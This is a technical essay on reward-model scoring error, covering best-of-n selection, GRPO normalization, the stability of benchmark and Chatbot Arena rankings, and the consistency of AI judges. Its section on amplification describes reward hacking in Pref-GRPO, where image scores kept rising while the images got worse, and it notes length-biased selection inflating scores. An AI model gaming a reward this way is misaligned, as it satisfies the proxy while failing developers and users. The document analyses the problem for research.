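Once a developer has chosen the labels, the loss and the training pairs, the reward model's scores determine which answers the language model learns to write. Errors in those scores matter little while good and bad answers are far apart. But a language model's answers tend to become more alike as it improves, as annotators' ratings suggested during Meta's work on Llama 2. The scoring errors don't necessarily shrink as the differences between answers do.

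### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write sixteen answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers varies normally with a standard deviation of s, and each score equals the quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer appears to be better than average by

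1.766 × √(s² + e²).

Part of that lead is luck, because an answer with a favorable error is more likely to win. The errors are independent of quality, so the covariance between score and quality is s², while the variance of the scores is s² + e². An answer that scores one point above average is therefore better by only

s² / (s² + e²)

of a point on average. This also holds for the winner, because nothing except its score determined the selection. With an error of 0.5, the results are as follows.

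| Spread of true quality (s) | Apparent gain | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0% |

When s is 0.25, four fifths of the apparent gain is error. Even if all sixteen answers are equally good, the winner seems better by 0.88. Choosing from 100 answers instead of sixteen doesn't change the share of the gain that is real. With s at 0.25, the apparent gain rises from 0.99 to 1.40 and the real gain from 0.20 to 0.28.

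Progress also becomes harder to verify. The developer can't rely on the winner's own score, which includes the luck that made it win, and needs a fresh judgment from people or another model. Suppose quality is measured in log-odds under the Bradley–Terry model. When s is 1, people would choose the selected answer over an ordinary one about 80% of the time, and about 20 comparisons would usually confirm the improvement. When s is 0.25, they would choose it about 55% of the time, and confirming the improvement would take more than 800 comparisons.

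Real errors are rarely independent. If a reward model overrates length, picking the best of sixteen will favor long answers on every prompt, and averaging over more prompts won't remove this bias. The scores of the selected answers can then keep rising even though the answers are no better, as in Wu's simulation.

### Dividing by the spread

Developers can also use the scores to train the language model itself. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The strength of the push on each answer is its advantage. In the formula given in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026),

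advantage = (score − group mean) / F,

where F is the standard deviation of the group's scores in standard GRPO and 1 in some other versions.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size of the differences. Four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers with scores of 2.51, 2.52, 2.53 and 2.54. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, only the sign of the difference remains. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 5, so what the reward model learned about size from ratings or choice frequencies has no effect.

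The loss is greatest when training has to make trade-offs between prompts. If the answers to one prompt differ only by a misspelled word, and one of the answers to another prompt gives dangerous health advice, both groups of answers get advantages of the same overall size. Dividing by the spread also changes the balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 0.02 should change the odds between two answers by only 2%. Dividing by a spread of 0.01 makes the gap 2, which would multiply the odds by 7.4.

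The effect is much milder when every answer is simply right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the combined push from a group is proportional to its standard deviation, σ, which is 0.33 when seven of eight answers are right and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. The seven-to-one group therefore has 66% of the influence of the even one. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the push is proportional to σ², and this figure falls to 44%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder". The wrong answer in the seven-to-one group does get an advantage of −2.65, whereas every advantage in the even group is 1 or −1, but the even group still has more influence overall.

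Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, using the titles that Reddit users had suggested in reply to the same request. They proved that with groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Scores that can take any value have no such limit. If the reward is the share of users who named a film, the division can magnify one user's vote by the number of users, so a film that one of 40 people suggested can get the same advantage as a film that all 40 suggested.

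A reward that developers meant to be minor can also dominate. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied AI agents that received a small bonus for predicting their next observation. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonus could become the main difference between the attempts' rewards. The division then cancelled the small coefficient meant to keep the bonus minor, and some steps had advantages of 5 to 9.

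### Does the amplification cause harm?

The best-known evidence comes from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained an image model using a reward model's scores for eight images per prompt. The scores kept rising while the images got worse, which researchers call reward hacking. With one reward model the images became unnaturally dark, and with another they became oversaturated and collapsed after about 160 steps. The second reward model's scores were more tightly clustered and it failed sooner, as expected if the division magnified trivial gaps.

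To fix this, they compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. The table shows scores on their benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges how well images match their prompts.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 |
| Scores from UnifiedReward | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares images directly | 69.46 |

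Most of the improvement came from using a different reward model. Converting the same scores to win rates added only 0.7 points, although it visibly reduced the drift towards dark images.

That smaller improvement also can't come from giving near-ties less weight. If eight images all have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores are. The method then divides the win rates by their spread, so a group of near-ties gets the same advantages as a group with large differences. Win rates do limit outliers, which may be why they made training more stable. An image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 from its score, while the top image in a ranking without ties gets 1.53 from its win rate. A more direct test of the amplification would keep the scores but not divide them by their spread.

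Other results suggest that the harm depends on the setting. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with fractional rewards, training became unstable after about 850 steps. With a limit on answer length and a different language model, the same rewards worked about as well as rewards of 0 or 1, and dividing by the spread improved both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that on a public opinion dataset, dividing by the spread made almost no difference with two answers per group and gave slightly worse results with four.

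### Scale and information

Razin and colleagues found that a language model learns slowly when its rewards vary little, which seems to conflict with the warnings about amplified gaps. But a small gap in scores can mean either that the reward model uses a small unit or that it has little information about which answer is better.

| Group of answers | True spread | Error | Spread of scores | Real share |
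|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 80% |
| Clear differences, all scores divided by ten | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 80% |
| Nearly equal answers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4% |

The scores in the second group are small but just as informative as those in the first, so dividing them by their spread restores a useful signal. In the third group, the scores are almost entirely noise, and dividing by their spread gives them full weight. The spread alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and here the uninformative scores vary more than the informative ones.

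Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common overall scale, but their main experiments used RLOO, which doesn't rescale rewards within each group. Their perfectly accurate reward model kept the order of the true rewards but shrank the differences between them, and its variance was only 0.11. The language model learned more slowly from it than from a reward model with a variance of 0.63 that correctly ranked 66% of the language model's own answer pairs. Dividing rewards by each group's spread might therefore have helped the accurate model considerably.

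Their results also show that a reward model needs accuracy as well as variance. Across the reward models in the main experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data, while an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

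Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, train at each step on the prompts where a model's attempts vary most in reward. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward hardly affects the update, and the penalties that apply equally to every prompt dominate. The models then drifted towards stock reasoning that looked varied but ignored the particular problem. Dropping low-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. Outcomes in tasks like these can often be checked, so a difference in reward usually reflects a real difference in success. With scores from a reward model, the same rule could keep the third group in the table and drop the second.

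### Subtle differences and ties

A benchmark in which the wrong answers are obviously bad doesn't show whether a reward model detects small differences. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with versions that contain subtle errors, and varies the style so that the wrong answer is sometimes better presented. Most of RewardBench 2 involves picking the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. It also has a section on ties, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several equally good answers. On these prompts, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between the two sets than the spread among the correct answers.

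Models score noticeably lower on these tests than on the original RewardBench. The best threshold method of Afsharrad and colleagues scored about 15 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, and the best version in the ResponseRank experiments reached only 56% on RewardBench 2. These experiments were designed to compare loss functions, so the scores don't show the limit of what reward models can do.

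*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares a wider range of models, many of them from 2024. One of its tests, PPE, has one part based on human votes and another based on answers that can be checked for correctness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest score on RewardBench, 93.8%, and the lowest on both parts of PPE, 56.6%. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because some models may have trained on its test data.

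Low accuracy on human votes can reflect divided opinion, since even a perfect model matches only 60% of votes that split 60 to 40. Divided opinion doesn't explain why the paper's own models scored between 61% and 67% on checkable answers, where perfect accuracy is possible.

### How stable are close rankings?

Leaderboards select the best of many noisy scores, as a developer does when choosing the best of sixteen answers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much this inflates the winner's score. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then rescale the average excess to the full number of tasks.

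On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Of the 173 models, 13 formed a leading group that the data couldn't rank. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Those seven increases may still be real, because earlier records were inflated too, but the scores alone don't establish that. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Halving the inflation itself takes about four times as many tasks.

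Rankings based on human votes can be even more fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced Bradley–Terry scores. In a Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model. Such a loss counts heavily because the Bradley–Terry model gives it a low probability. If a language model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its score down nineteen times as hard as a win pushes it up.

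The tiny percentage is less alarming than it seems. For two evenly matched models with n votes between them, removing about √n well-chosen votes moves the estimated difference by one standard error. Removing 200 such votes out of 10,000 (2%), or 2,000 out of a million (0.2%), would therefore erase a lead of two standard errors. A clear result can depend on a very small share of a large dataset, but if removing two votes is enough to change the leader, the top two models were practically tied.

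Huang and colleagues confirmed that the narrow margin mattered. After they removed every contest involving the second-place model, it took 38 votes to change the leader. The ranking was more stable in MT-bench, where experts judged 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three deliberately chosen votes also changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Moving the lower-ranked model's confidence interval entirely above the other's took about 13 times as many changes on average. Changing votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. The fragility therefore matters most when someone manipulates the votes, or when readers treat the gap between first and second place as a real difference.

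The choice of questions also matters. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on questions that didn't unusually favor one developer's models. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of five benchmarks, models within one percentage point of each other changed places more often than with random sets of questions.

Picking the worse of two nearly equal models does little harm. Such errors matter more when a developer makes fifty small changes in a row and keeps each one that seems to help, because an apparent improvement of half a point per change could come entirely from keeping changes that scored well by chance.

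### Acting only on clear differences

One remedy is to ignore score gaps below a threshold. In the model of quality and error from the start of this section, suppose the developer wants to be 90% sure that the higher-scoring of two answers is really better. When s is 1 and e is 0.5, the scores must differ by at least 1.0, and 52% of pairs do. When s is 0.25, with e unchanged, they must differ by at least 2.0, and only 1% of pairs do. A threshold set early in training would therefore become too low as answers grew more alike, and raising it to the correct level would exclude almost all pairs.

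A fixed threshold also treats all answers as equally hard to score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead trains a model to give each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that A is better than B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. A wide distribution indicates uncertainty, and one with two peaks may indicate disagreement among annotators. The best version averaged 68.9% on the three benchmarks other than RewardBench, compared with 66.2% for GPT-4o. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

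Its training also blurs the difference between being unsure which answer is better and being confident that they are equal. The loss counts a prediction as correct only when the chosen answer's rating is strictly higher. If annotators split evenly on two equally good answers, giving both a certain rating of 7 would make the loss infinite, while spreading the probability over many ratings would keep it low. The loss therefore favors uncertain ratings even for answers that the model could confidently rate as equal. Training on explicit ties would avoid this if the loss counted equal ratings as correct for them.

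### Repeating the judgment

Averaging several independent scores reduces the error, as with the raters in Broukhim and colleagues' study. When s is 0.25 and e is 0.5, four scores per answer raise the share of the apparent gain that is real from 20% to 50%, and sixteen raise it to 80%. So when answers become four times as similar, restoring the original reliability takes sixteen times as many judgments.

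As in Lee's calculations with correlated votes, repetition can't remove an error that all the judgments share. If half of the error variance is shared, the real share can't rise above 33%, however many judgments the developer collects. Asking the same AI model again is therefore a poor substitute for asking different judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran several AI judges on identical inputs. The top-ranked model never changed, but the judges reversed their verdicts on close calls about 40% of the time, so repeating those verdicts would average out some noise. Claude Haiku reversed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, which leaves almost nothing for repetition to correct. A judge that consistent can still be wrong. On the same benchmark, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 18% of the pairs of chatbots in opposite orders.

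Noise in individual comparisons does less damage when each output is compared many times. In *Pref-GRPO*, randomly reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training lowered the benchmark score from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 from training on scores for individual images. Comparing all pairs among eight images instead of scoring each one raised reward computation time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

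### Checking what can be checked

When a program can test an answer, the developer doesn't need to infer the answer's quality from preferences. Lambert treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a separate stage from preference tuning, which relies on noisier data and mostly teaches style and other subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. Testing whether code runs correctly or a sum is right can detect a small but decisive error that annotators miss. Because these tests give rewards of 0 or 1, they also limit how much GRPO can magnify a difference when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

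Checks still leave sampling error. The leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests, were inflated because its 500 tasks are only a sample. Checks also don't measure which of two correct answers is clearer or more useful. As language models get more of the checkable parts right, more of the remaining differences between their answers will be ones that only people's preferences can settle, and many of those will be small.
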